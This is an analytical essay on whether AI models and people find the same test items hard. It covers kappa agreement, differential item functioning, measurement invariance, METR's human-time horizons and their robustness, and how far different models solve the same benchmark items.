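In HumanVQA, the best agreement between a model and the majority of participants was a kappa of about 0.4. The average agreement between one participant and the majority of the others was 0.63 when people read the question first and had unlimited time. Both figures measure agreement with a majority, so 0.63 is the appropriate standard for the models.

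Their data also suggest that people and models may have disagreed on some questions because the screen made those questions harder for people. Eleven of the stronger models solved some questions that most people missed, and 76% of these came from three benchmarks that supplied only 30% of all items. Many of those questions are about small details in large photographs, which people saw at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in on. In one case, 13 of 14 models of one type answered correctly, while no more than two of five people did under any viewing condition.

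### Whether stronger models are less human-like

Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model that Inani and colleagues tested, had the lowest correlations with people. Prompting the models to generate hints for themselves raised every model's accuracy but lowered the correlation for three of the four. These results suggest that models become less human-like as they improve. The results for children's tasks suggest the opposite, and those for exam questions showed no clear effect of model size.

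The results of *More Accurate, Less Human* are more mixed than its title suggests. Athreya and Malladi compared 45 vision models with ten people on 80 silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, and only four of these agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. Yet over all 45 models, accuracy had a positive rank correlation of 0.38 with kappa, the measure of agreement with people (approximate interval 0.10 to 0.61), so the more accurate models tended to be slightly more human-like. The study does show that accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a model's errors match people's. SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, while CLIP, a similar kind of model, was about as accurate as people and shared nearly as many errors with them as they did with one another.

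Other evidence comes from attempts to test new exam questions on language models instead of students. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite two results from 2024. In one, researchers asked models to answer science questions as students of different abilities would, then scored whether accuracy rose with the requested ability. GPT-4 scored 0.74 and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.86. In the other, smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger models did.

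However, imitating a student is a different task from answering as well as possible. Zhou and colleagues' own experiment used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical student's answers, the difficulties estimated from its responses had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the students'. They then gave it profiles listing which of five skills each imaginary student had and lacked. The correlation rose to 0.86 with randomly chosen profiles and to 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched the real students. This was the best result among eight model settings. The profiles didn't make the problems harder for Gemini itself, so the correlation of 0.86 reflects its knowledge of which problems require which skills. Similarly, a poor imitation of students isn't evidence that a model itself finds different problems hard.

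Floor and ceiling effects could explain much of the remaining conflict. Suppose people and models find the same items hard, with half the items at a difficulty of −1 and half at 1 on the Rasch scale, and each model tries every item ten times. A model of ability 0 succeeds on half its attempts, and its success rates correlate with item easiness at about 0.85. For a model of ability 4, which succeeds on 97% of its attempts, the correlation is only 0.37, as it is for a model of ability −4. As models improved, they would therefore seem to become more human-like and then less so, even though the order of difficulty never changed.

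Tan and colleagues included many small models that performed near chance on some tasks, so some of the rise in agreement may come from models starting to score above chance. In Inani and colleagues' analogy study, Llama 3.1 70B reached 91.5% with the improved prompt, and they suggest that a ceiling effect lowered the correlations.

The Dutch puzzles allow a rough check because van Noord and Voors report model accuracy separately for puzzles that all three people solved and for those that none did. Under the Rasch model, moving from one item to an easier one multiplies the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by the same factor for every test-taker. The table compares this factor with the difference in accuracy.

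| Model | Solved by no one | Solved by all three | Difference in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 55.8% | 34.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 78.9% | 47.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 87.4% | 40.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 95.3% | 22.8 | 7.7 |

Measured by the difference in points, difficulty for humans affects the best model only half as much as it affects GPT-4.1. The odds ratio is nearly the same for both, and lower for the two weaker models. The best model failed so few of the easy puzzles that its true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 30, so this doesn't prove that the relation is constant. But it shows that the choice of measure alone can make a stronger model look less human-like.

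Whether models and humans find the same items hard also depends on which humans are compared. In mathematics and sentence understanding, Tan and colleagues found that the smallest models' answers were most similar to those of less able children, and larger models' answers to those of more able children. In HumanVQA, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 93.5% of questions correctly, and its errors overlapped most with those of people who knew the question in advance and could take their time. The errors of several weaker models overlapped most with those of people who had seen the picture for 80 milliseconds. On this evidence, stronger models don't generally differ more from people in which items they find hard, though they may resemble more capable or less hurried people.

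### Differential item functioning, step by step

A correlation doesn't show which items cause a disagreement. Psychologists look for those items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when an item is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another.

Suppose 100 people and 100 models take a test, and we want to check whether two of its items, P and Q, are equally hard for people and models with similar scores. We divide all 200 into low and high scorers based on the remaining items. Say 80 of the people are low scorers and 80 of the models are high scorers. We then compare people's and models' success rates on each of the two items within each score group.

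| | People, low | Models, low | People, high | Models, high | All people | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item P | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 48% | 72% |
| Item Q | 60% | 30% | 90% | 72% | 66% | 64% |

Item P has no DIF, because people and models with similar scores on the rest of the test do equally well on it. Models do much better in the totals in the last two columns only because more of them are high scorers. On item Q, models do worse than people at either level of ability, but the totals are equal because a larger share of the models are high scorers.

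We can measure the size of the DIF by comparing odds. Among low scorers, the odds of solving item Q are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, for people and 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, for models. Among high scorers, they are 9 for people and 2.57 for models. People's odds are 3.5 times the models' in both groups. The natural logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, so item Q is 1.25 logits (units on the Rasch scale) harder for models. A real analysis would use more than two levels of ability and test whether the difference could be due to chance.

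The gap between people and models can vary with ability. If people's success on an item rose from 40% among low scorers to 80% among high scorers, while models' success rose only from 50% to 60%, the item would favour models among low scorers and people among high scorers. Psychologists call this non-uniform DIF. In the two-parameter model, it means the item's discrimination differs between people and models.

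A high correlation can hide DIF. Suppose 20 items have difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2 logits for people, and two of them, one easy and one hard, are 1.5 logits harder for models. The two sets of difficulties still correlate at about 0.94. A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the human and model difficulties are. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human values but a typical error of 1.9 logits, on items whose difficulties spanned only four logits.

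DIF can only be measured relative to the other items. If every item were 1.25 logits harder for models, the data would look the same as if the models had less ability. If half the items favoured people and half favoured models, we could not tell from the answers which half gave a fair comparison. Researchers therefore need some items that they have good reason to consider equally suitable for both groups.

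### A test with difficulties fixed by people

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, looked for shifts of this kind using 14 survey questions about digital skills. Respondents rated their ability to do things like send a file or scan a device for malware without help, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Song and Hong estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 6,245 Korean adults, then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answer as 1,300 imaginary people who matched the adult population in age, education, region and sex.

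Seven questions were about computers and seven were about mobile devices. Each set had a question about malware which, relative to the other questions, was 1.8 logits harder for simulated people than for real ones. This means that a simulated person's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers on that question were about one-sixth those of a real person with the same overall skill.

Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaire quality, would not have revealed this. It measures how consistently the answers to different questions go together, and it was 0.94 for both sets of simulated answers and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the real ones. Yet real people chose "not at all" in 21.5% of answers about computers, and simulated people in only 0.2%. A difference remained even when the model's instructions said that the simulated person had not used the internet in the past month.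 In those cases, 17% of the simulated answers about computers were "not at all", compared with 78% of the answers from real people who had not used the internet in that time.

The study doesn't show what is hard for gpt-oss-120b itself, because the questions are self-ratings of skill and the model answered them while portraying other people. All 1,300 simulated respondents also came from this one model, so the results may not apply to others. For benchmarks, the study is useful as an example of method. If researchers fix item difficulties from human data, they can see exactly which items and answers depart from the human pattern.

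### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance extends the idea behind DIF to a whole test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability or trait, g for the group, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that people and models with the same ability have the same probability of giving any particular set of answers. Item Q violates this because a low-scoring person has a 60% chance of solving it, while a low-scoring model has a 30% chance.

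In practice, researchers often fit a straight line for each item and compare the lines between groups:

score on item = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of 0, and the loading is how much the score rises with ability. Suppose an item has an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.2 for people. If models have the same values, the item works the same way in both groups, provided the noise is also the same. If the models' intercept is 0.3 and their loading is still 0.2, the item measures the ability equally well among models, but comparing people's and models' average scores on it would be unfair. If the models' intercept is 0.5 but their loading is only 0.02, the item barely measures that ability among models.

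A human-model correlation could not reveal this last case. If average ability is 0 in both groups, people and models both average 0.5 on the item, so it looks equally hard for both. To detect the difference, researchers must check whether models that do well on the other items also do well on this one, which requires results from many models. An item can therefore be equally hard for people and models even if it measures reasoning in people and something else in models, such as a tendency to choose a particular answer.

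This test is harder to run on models than on people. Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what population of models a sample should represent, or whether one model should count as an individual or as a population. Thousands of public models exist, but many are versions of a few originals. Treating these versions as independent would make the loadings look far more certain than they are.

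### Whether to give human tests to AI

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Sühr and colleagues use these problems to argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. Psychologists choose test items and interpret scores using data from a particular human population. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so its score has no established meaning as a measure of a human trait until someone shows that the test works the same way for models.

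Their example is personality tests, on which language models often have average scores similar to people's. Human averages on a scale from 1 to 5 tend to be near the middle. Many questions are also reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that gives the same answer to every question will therefore often score near the middle too. The match with people is weak evidence of a human-like personality because a model with no consistent traits could easily produce it.

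When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image benchmarks with new pictures, the models' accuracies changed but their ranking stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks can therefore be useful for ranking models without measuring a human trait. But they add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so the finding does not support comparisons between models and people.

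A better reply is that measurement invariance is an empirical question, and researchers can answer it only by giving models the human tests. Sühr and colleagues do this when they compare loadings from people's and a language model's answers to a personality test. Their argument is convincing against interpreting a model's score as a human IQ or personality profile without evidence of invariance. But researchers can still use the same items to find out where people and models differ, or to report what share of them a model solved. If they used only tests designed for AI, they would lose the human results they need to detect DIF between people and models.

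### What a low correlation supports

Before interpreting a low human-model correlation, researchers need to rule out noise, a narrow range of difficulty, and success rates close to the floor or ceiling. Many of the correlations in these studies fail at least one of these checks. The analogy study had too few items, and every model scored at the floor on mental rotation.

If a correlation stays well below the noise ceiling after these checks, the best explanation is that items are hard for people and models for partly different reasons. The studies suggest several reasons, including details too small to see on a screen, unfamiliar words, a tempting wrong answer, and objects that a model can't reliably count. Some of these have little to do with the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, a person who can't make out a road sign in a small photograph may still reason well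 about road signs.

A model can have an ability even if its success rates don't correlate with people's. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every mathematics item that Tan and colleagues kept for their comparison with children, so the models' success rates did not vary and their correlation with the children's is undefined. A model that failed every item would also have an undefined correlation. To show that a model lacks an ability, researchers have to show that it fails items that require the ability, even after they remove other obstacles such as unclear images, confusing instructions or too little time to reason.

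## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty for models

Human completion time can rank tasks by difficulty even when nearly everyone completes them, which success rates can't do. METR therefore uses completion time to measure difficulty and estimates how quickly each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Researchers can also use its data to check whether models struggle with the same tasks for reasons that completion time doesn't capture.

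### METR's model

Kwa and colleagues predict how often an AI agent, which is a model together with the software that lets it use tools, will complete a task:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and σ is the logistic function from the Rasch model. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In the study, agents typically succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 0.86. With that slope, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

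The equation looks like item response theory (IRT), with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But IRT would fit each task's difficulty to the agents' results. METR sets the difficulties in advance from human completion times, so its predictions can fail. If human time were unrelated to difficulty for models, the fitted slopes would be close to zero.

METR's equation also has a slope for each agent, whereas the two-parameter model has one for each item. An agent with a shallow slope can therefore do worse than another on short tasks and better on long ones. But the equation can't describe differences between tasks of the same length, because it predicts the same success rate for an agent on all of them.

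In a March 2026 note, METR compared this equation with about a dozen alternatives by fitting each to part of the data and predicting results on held-out task families. A version with one slope for all agents predicted best. With a common slope, the best-fitting horizon depends only on an agent's total score, with tasks from large families weighted less. Two agents with the same weighted total would get the same horizon even if one had solved the short tasks and the other the long ones. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point by approximately reproducing METR's trend using only total scores on HCAST, the largest of the three task suites. Like any total score, a time horizon doesn't show which tasks an agent solved, so we need the results on individual tasks to find out what the tasks have in common.

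### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged all the models' success rates on each task and fitted a straight line relating this average to the logarithm of human completion time. Average success fell by about seven percentage points with each doubling of human time. The study reports R², the share of the variation that the line explains, as 0.83 in a figure and about 0.80 in the text. An R² of 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of −0.91.

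This very strong relation is for the average of many models. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each model, so human time predicts a single model's results less well. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, it would get the same result in all six attempts on only about 3% of them. Human time therefore predicts GPT-5's average success rate on these tasks but is little help in predicting which of them it can do.

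Critics have also asked how much of the fit comes from combining very different suites. One early critic calculated R² separately for each suite and got 0.27 for SWAA (whose tasks take seconds), 0.48 for HCAST and 0.01 for RE-Bench. Leaving out the 21 HCAST tasks whose lengths are only researchers' estimates lowered the HCAST figure to 0.41. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* later reran the analysis from METR's public data and also got 0.48 for HCAST, and 0.51 for HCAST and RE-Bench together.

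The HCAST figure is the most informative. Human time explains about half of the variation in average success across its 97 tasks. Fisher's interval for that R² is about 0.33 to 0.61, and it would be wider if it allowed for related tasks. The RE-Bench figure can be ignored because all its tasks are about eight hours long. The SWAA figure isn't very informative because every model from GPT-3.5 onwards solved at least 95% of SWAA tasks, so differences between tasks in average success come mostly from GPT-2 and GPT-3.

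One of the people who built SWAA replied that a narrower range of task lengths naturally lowers R². In a benchmark of only 47-minute tasks, human time could explain none of the variation, however well it measured difficulty. METR created SWAA partly to widen the range. The reply is largely right. If the logarithms of human time vary half as much within HCAST as in the whole collection, the formula for a narrowed range predicts that R² would fall from 0.83 to 0.55 even with the same underlying relation throughout. The commenter's rerun also found nearly the same slope without SWAA, a fall of 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 when SWAA is included. So the relation isn't only a difference between SWAA and the other tasks.

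But the reply also means that 0.83 partly reflects how METR assembled its tasks. Besides being shorter than HCAST tasks, SWAA tasks are single questions, often multiple-choice, and people's times on them exclude reading the general instructions. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two suites. The HCAST figure is more relevant for predicting which of two software tasks will be harder for a model.

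Even among longer tasks, the strength of the relation between human time and difficulty for AIs varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AIs, based on results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AIs than a 3-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time people spend reading instructions may explain some of the flat stretch.

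### Why models' success rates correlate

Different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, and human completion time explains part of this overlap. Kwa and colleagues correlated the success rates of each pair of models across tasks, and they report an average correlation of about 0.73 in the main text and 0.71 in an appendix. They don't explain the difference, but some appendix analyses used a slightly different version of the data.

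A correlation of 0.7 is high, but the range of task difficulty alone would produce much of it. GPT-4o solved 98% of SWAA tasks, 30% of HCAST and none of RE-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 100%, 58% and 4%. If the two models' successes were independent within each suite, their correlation over all 170 tasks would still be about 0.37, because both solve nearly all the tasks that take people seconds and far fewer of those that take hours. Any two competent agents would show this pattern, even if they were good at quite different kinds of software work.

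To look beyond the effect of task length, Kwa and colleagues calculated each model's excess success rate on each task:

excess = (observed success rate − predicted success rate) / predicted success rate

Each model's fitted curve predicts its success rate on a task from the time humans take to complete it. A model's excess rate is how far its actual success rate falls above or below that prediction. If human time explained everything the models had in common, their excess rates would be unrelated. The average correlation was 0.38, so when one model does better or worse on a task than predicted, other models tend to deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues conclude that additional factors affect success across models.

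A fall from 0.71 to 0.38 is about what we'd expect if human time explains a large part of the agreement but not all of it. The partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related after removing what a straight line on a third can explain. For models A and B and the logarithm of human time t, it is:

partial r = (r_AB − r_At × r_Bt) / √((1 − r_At²)(1 − r_Bt²))

If the models correlate at 0.71 with each other and at −0.7 with time, the partial correlation is (0.71 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.43.

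The answer depends heavily on the −0.7, which is only an illustration. The R² of 0.83 gives a rough estimate to use instead. It implies that the models' average success rate correlates with human time at −0.91. If the models' success rates all vary equally and correlate with one another at 0.71, each must then correlate with time at about −0.78. That lowers the partial correlation between models, controlling for time, to only 0.26. Under either assumption, the models have something in common besides human time, but it could be modest.

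### Problems with the excess success rate

The excess success rate is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, divided by the predicted rate, so it isn't a partial correlation. If a model solves a task 75% of the time when its predicted rate is 50%, its excess is 0.5. If it solves another task 50% of the time when its predicted rate is 2%, its excess is 24. The second excess is 48 times the first, though the gap between observed and predicted rates is only about twice as large (48 percentage points versus 25). The excess can never fall below −1.

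A single task like the second can determine the correlation. Suppose two models have excess rates of 0.5 or −0.5 on 99 tasks, with no relation between them, and both have an excess of 24 on one more. Their correlation across all 100 tasks is 0.96. If they instead agree perfectly on the 99 tasks, but only one of them ever solves the last task, the correlation is about 0.01. The reported 0.38 could therefore be too high or too low. Elsewhere in the study, Kwa and colleagues use the plain difference between observed and predicted rates, which avoids the problem, but they don't report how that difference correlates between models.

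Errors in the human times could also create a positive correlation. If METR's contractors happened to be slow on an easy task, every model would appear to do better than predicted. Suppose true human time is the only thing two models have in common. Each would then correlate with it at √0.71, or 0.84, in size. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, METR's estimate of the noise in a single person's time would imply a reliability of about 0.95. Controlling for the measured times would then leave a partial correlation of about 0.11 between the models. Errors in human times therefore probably account for some of the remaining agreement, but not all of it.

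### Which tasks are harder than their length suggests

If models unexpectedly succeed or fail on the same tasks, those tasks may have other features in common. Kwa and colleagues rated HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that they expected to make tasks "messy" in the way real work often is, such as an environment that changes on its own, a limited number of queries, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Each additional feature lowered average success on HCAST by about eight percentage points relative to what task length predicted, and the number of features explained a quarter of the variation in the difference between actual and predicted success.

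This is the study's best evidence about what makes tasks hard across models, apart from how long they take humans. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when each test of it was costly. But Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the features partly because those features seemed to be hard for the models of the time, which would exaggerate the relation between the features and difficulty. No task had more than eight of the 16 features, so the results are also weak evidence about very messy work.

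A 2026 attempt to predict which tasks would be unexpectedly hard for newer models was much less successful. A researcher with access to METR's tasks had GPT-5.4 enter each HCAST and RE-Bench environment and rate the task on about 25 factors. These included whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether the task required new ideas and whether it resembled tasks that AI developers train on. The researcher then compared the ratings with how far, on average, four models (two versions of Claude Opus and two OpenAI models) scored above or below their predicted success rates.

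The three factors the researcher had chosen in advance as the most promising all had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In a wider set, the only factor significant in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. The confidence intervals were wide, and GPT-5.4 may have rated some tasks badly, so important factors could still exist. For now, though, nobody can reliably predict which of METR's tasks will be harder for models than for people. Intuition can also fail for single tasks. When METR renamed the files in one task, it took people longer but became easier for OpenAI's o1.

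### Learning difficulty from models instead

Researchers can also estimate difficulty from models' results first, then compare it with human time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this by fitting the two-parameter model from item response theory to results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks of programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and professional work. Only 51% of the possible model-task pairs had results, because not every model had attempted every task. The fit used no human times and gave each task a difficulty and a discrimination.

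On METR's tasks, the learned difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks that took people 2.26 times as long. Liu and colleagues then used this fit to estimate human times for the other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates rose with the annotators' time categories and matched them better than estimates Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, their estimates had an R² of 0.45 with the time the first human competitor took.

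The 0.81 figure shows that METR's result doesn't depend on fixing difficulty from human times in advance. But it isn't independent confirmation, because it uses the same tasks and human times and many of the same model results. It also includes SWAA, so it benefits from the same wide range of task lengths. The lower figure on Cybench is a better test because the line came from other tasks. However, Liu and colleagues had to leave out the challenges that no model solved.

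BRIDGE's estimates of human time also assume the relation that we want to test. BRIDGE will overestimate the human time for a task that is hard for models but quick for people. The error could be very large outside software. METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models have trouble perceiving what is on the screen. A two-minute visual task could be as hard for a model as a software task of 80 to 200 minutes, and BRIDGE would estimate its human time in that range.

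A third approach combines the other two, using human time to set a task's expected difficulty and the models' results to determine how far the task departs from it. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data that took this approach found large departures. A task one standard deviation harder than expected was as hard for models as a typical task 4.7 times as long, so a ten-minute task of this kind would be about as hard as a typical 47-minute one.

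Some of this spread comes from errors in the human times. By METR's estimates of the noise, these errors would account for about a quarter of the variance on a task with one human time, and just under half on a task with only a researcher's estimate. Most of the rest probably comes from some tasks being relatively easier or harder for models than for people. That would fit GPT-5's results, since it either always or never solved most tasks near its horizon.

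### How much the horizons depend on the analysis

Since human time ranks similar tasks poorly, a model's estimated horizon can change noticeably with the estimation method. In its March 2026 note, METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. When METR counted all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better. Under the logistic curve, a strong model should almost never fail very short tasks. A few such failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length.

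Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowered the model's horizon by 40%, mostly because this removed its strong results on RE-Bench. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this correction very uncertain. Almost all the resulting estimates fell within the original confidence interval, which was already wide. METR is more concerned about the choice of tasks and about human time being "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty for models.

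Comparisons over time are more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version. This is expected because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon and leaves the rate of growth unchanged. The growth rate could still be wrong if the error varies with task length. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the times for long tasks more than for short ones, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data.

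The steady trend is therefore weak evidence that human time measures how difficult individual tasks are for models. Models could improve steadily on METR's collection as a whole even if human time badly misranked many tasks by their difficulty for models.

### Longer tasks and other kinds of work

The range of METR's tasks also limits what the analysis can show about the strongest models. The January 2026 version of METR's suite contains 66 SWAA tasks, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench, and none takes people more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The strongest models' few remaining failures are mostly on long tasks, whose lengths METR knows least well.

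Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some of the new tasks test judgement. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

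In some areas, task length may not be a useful measure of difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that on tests of video understanding, the length of a video was too weakly related to difficulty to estimate a time horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR calls this puzzling, since price should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. Price also reflects factors such as urgency and the client's budget, so the result is weaker evidence against human time than a direct measurement would be. Timing people directly on SWE-Lancer would be useful because its jobs are software work, where METR's own tasks show the strongest relation between human time and model success.

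## Whether different models solve the same items

METR found that models' success rates tend to rise and fall together across its tasks. Other researchers have compared which items each model solved, and their results seem to conflict. On one mathematics benchmark, models from different companies solved mostly the same problems. But on a benchmark of professional tasks, the two best models both passed less than a third of the tasks that at least one of them passed. Much of the conflict disappears after adjusting for how many items each model solved and how many attempts it had.

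### Shared successes on four benchmarks

The best evidence that models solve the same items comes from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch AI pooled 127 runs and sorted them into six groups, including 32 runs of GPT-5 and 16 of ChatGPT Agent. Of the 290 problems, 165 were solved in at least one run, and 140 of those were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did.

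We can work out the overlap between GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from the published counts. Over all its runs, GPT-5 solved 134 problems and ChatGPT Agent solved 142. The other groups added only 13 problems to reach the total of 165, so these two solved 152 between them and have 124 in common. Their overlap is 124/152, or 0.82. Given many attempts, the two models can therefore solve mostly the same problems, but their success rates may still differ, because a problem that GPT-5 solved 30 times and ChatGPT Agent solved once counts as shared.

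These figures are from October 2025 and cover the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the hardest tier.

The case for different profiles rests mainly on *KWBench*, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 of 223 professional tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47. Both models passed 26 of the same tasks, an overlap of 0.32 (tasks passed by both divided by tasks passed by at least one). If their successes were unrelated, we would expect 61 × 47 / 223, or about 13, shared tasks and an overlap of 0.14. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed, they would share 47 tasks and the overlap would be 0.77. The observed 26 is about two fifths of the way from 13 to 47. *KWBench* interprets the gap between 0.32 and 0.77 as a sign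 that the models recognise different kinds of problem, but allows that a single ability with measurement noise could also fit.

Two other benchmarks appear to lie between these extremes. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from an online forum. Of the 193 puzzles with a valid result from every model, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 148. At least one model solved 176 (91.2%), but only 50 (25.9%) were solved by all nine. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Embodied Agent Arena, which includes 157 planning tasks, such as household chores in simulated homes. The best of ten models, Astra, completed 126. Gemini 4 Argon completed 11 that Astra did not, and the other eight models added only 5 more, for a total of 142.

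The table compares two leading models on each benchmark. The FrontierMath row combines all runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, while the other rows use one run per model.

| Study | Items | Solved by each | Solved by both | Overlap | Overlap by chance | Overlap if nested | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 290 | 142 and 134 | 124 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 193 | 148 and 139 | 127 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
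| Huang and colleagues | 157 | 126 and 110 | 99 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| *KWBench* | 223 | 61 and 47 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

The overlap on the planning tasks is much closer to FrontierMath's than to KWBench's, but most of it comes from the two models' high scores. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0.36 on the planning tasks and 0.32 on KWBench, a difference far too small to matter with so few items. FrontierMath has a much higher kappa, but it is also the only row in which each model had many attempts.

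### Comparing models with their own repeat runs

GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath's hardest tier showed that the problems a model solves can differ between runs about as much as they differ between models. Epoch AI's larger set of repeat runs gives a better estimate of this variation for the easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 85 problems in an average run and 101 at least once in an average pair of runs, so it solved about 69 in both. The overlap, which is the number solved in both runs divided by the number solved in at least one, was therefore about 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.62 for ChatGPT Agent.

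A simple formula separates this noise from real differences between models. Suppose model A has a probability *a* of solving an item and model B has a probability *b*. The chance that one succeeds and the other fails is *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two runs of model A disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two runs of model B with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). If we subtract the average of these two from the disagreement between the models, we get:

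excess disagreement = (*a* − *b*)²

The average excess over all items is the mean squared difference between the two models' true success rates. It is zero only if the models have the same true success rate on every item.

To test whether hints helped, Sharma and colleagues ran two of their models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, twice. About 210 puzzles had no hints, so their prompts were identical in both runs. On these puzzles, neither model's accuracy changed by more than 1.4 percentage points, but each model went from right to wrong on between 9 and 13 puzzles and from wrong to right on a similar number. Each model's results therefore differed between runs on about 10% of puzzles, while the two models' results differed from each other on 17%. The excess of about seven points corresponds to a typical difference of about 26 percentage points between the models' true success rates on a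 puzzle. So the models do differ, but noise accounts for more than half of their disagreement.

Adding the second-best model, Opus 5.5, helped about as much as running the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a second time. Opus 5.5 solved 12 puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, and a second run of GPT-6.1 Sol solved between 9 and 13 that its first run missed. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 that GPT-6.1 Sol missed, which suggests a real difference between those two models, though Opus 4.8 ran in different software and with no limit on its reasoning.

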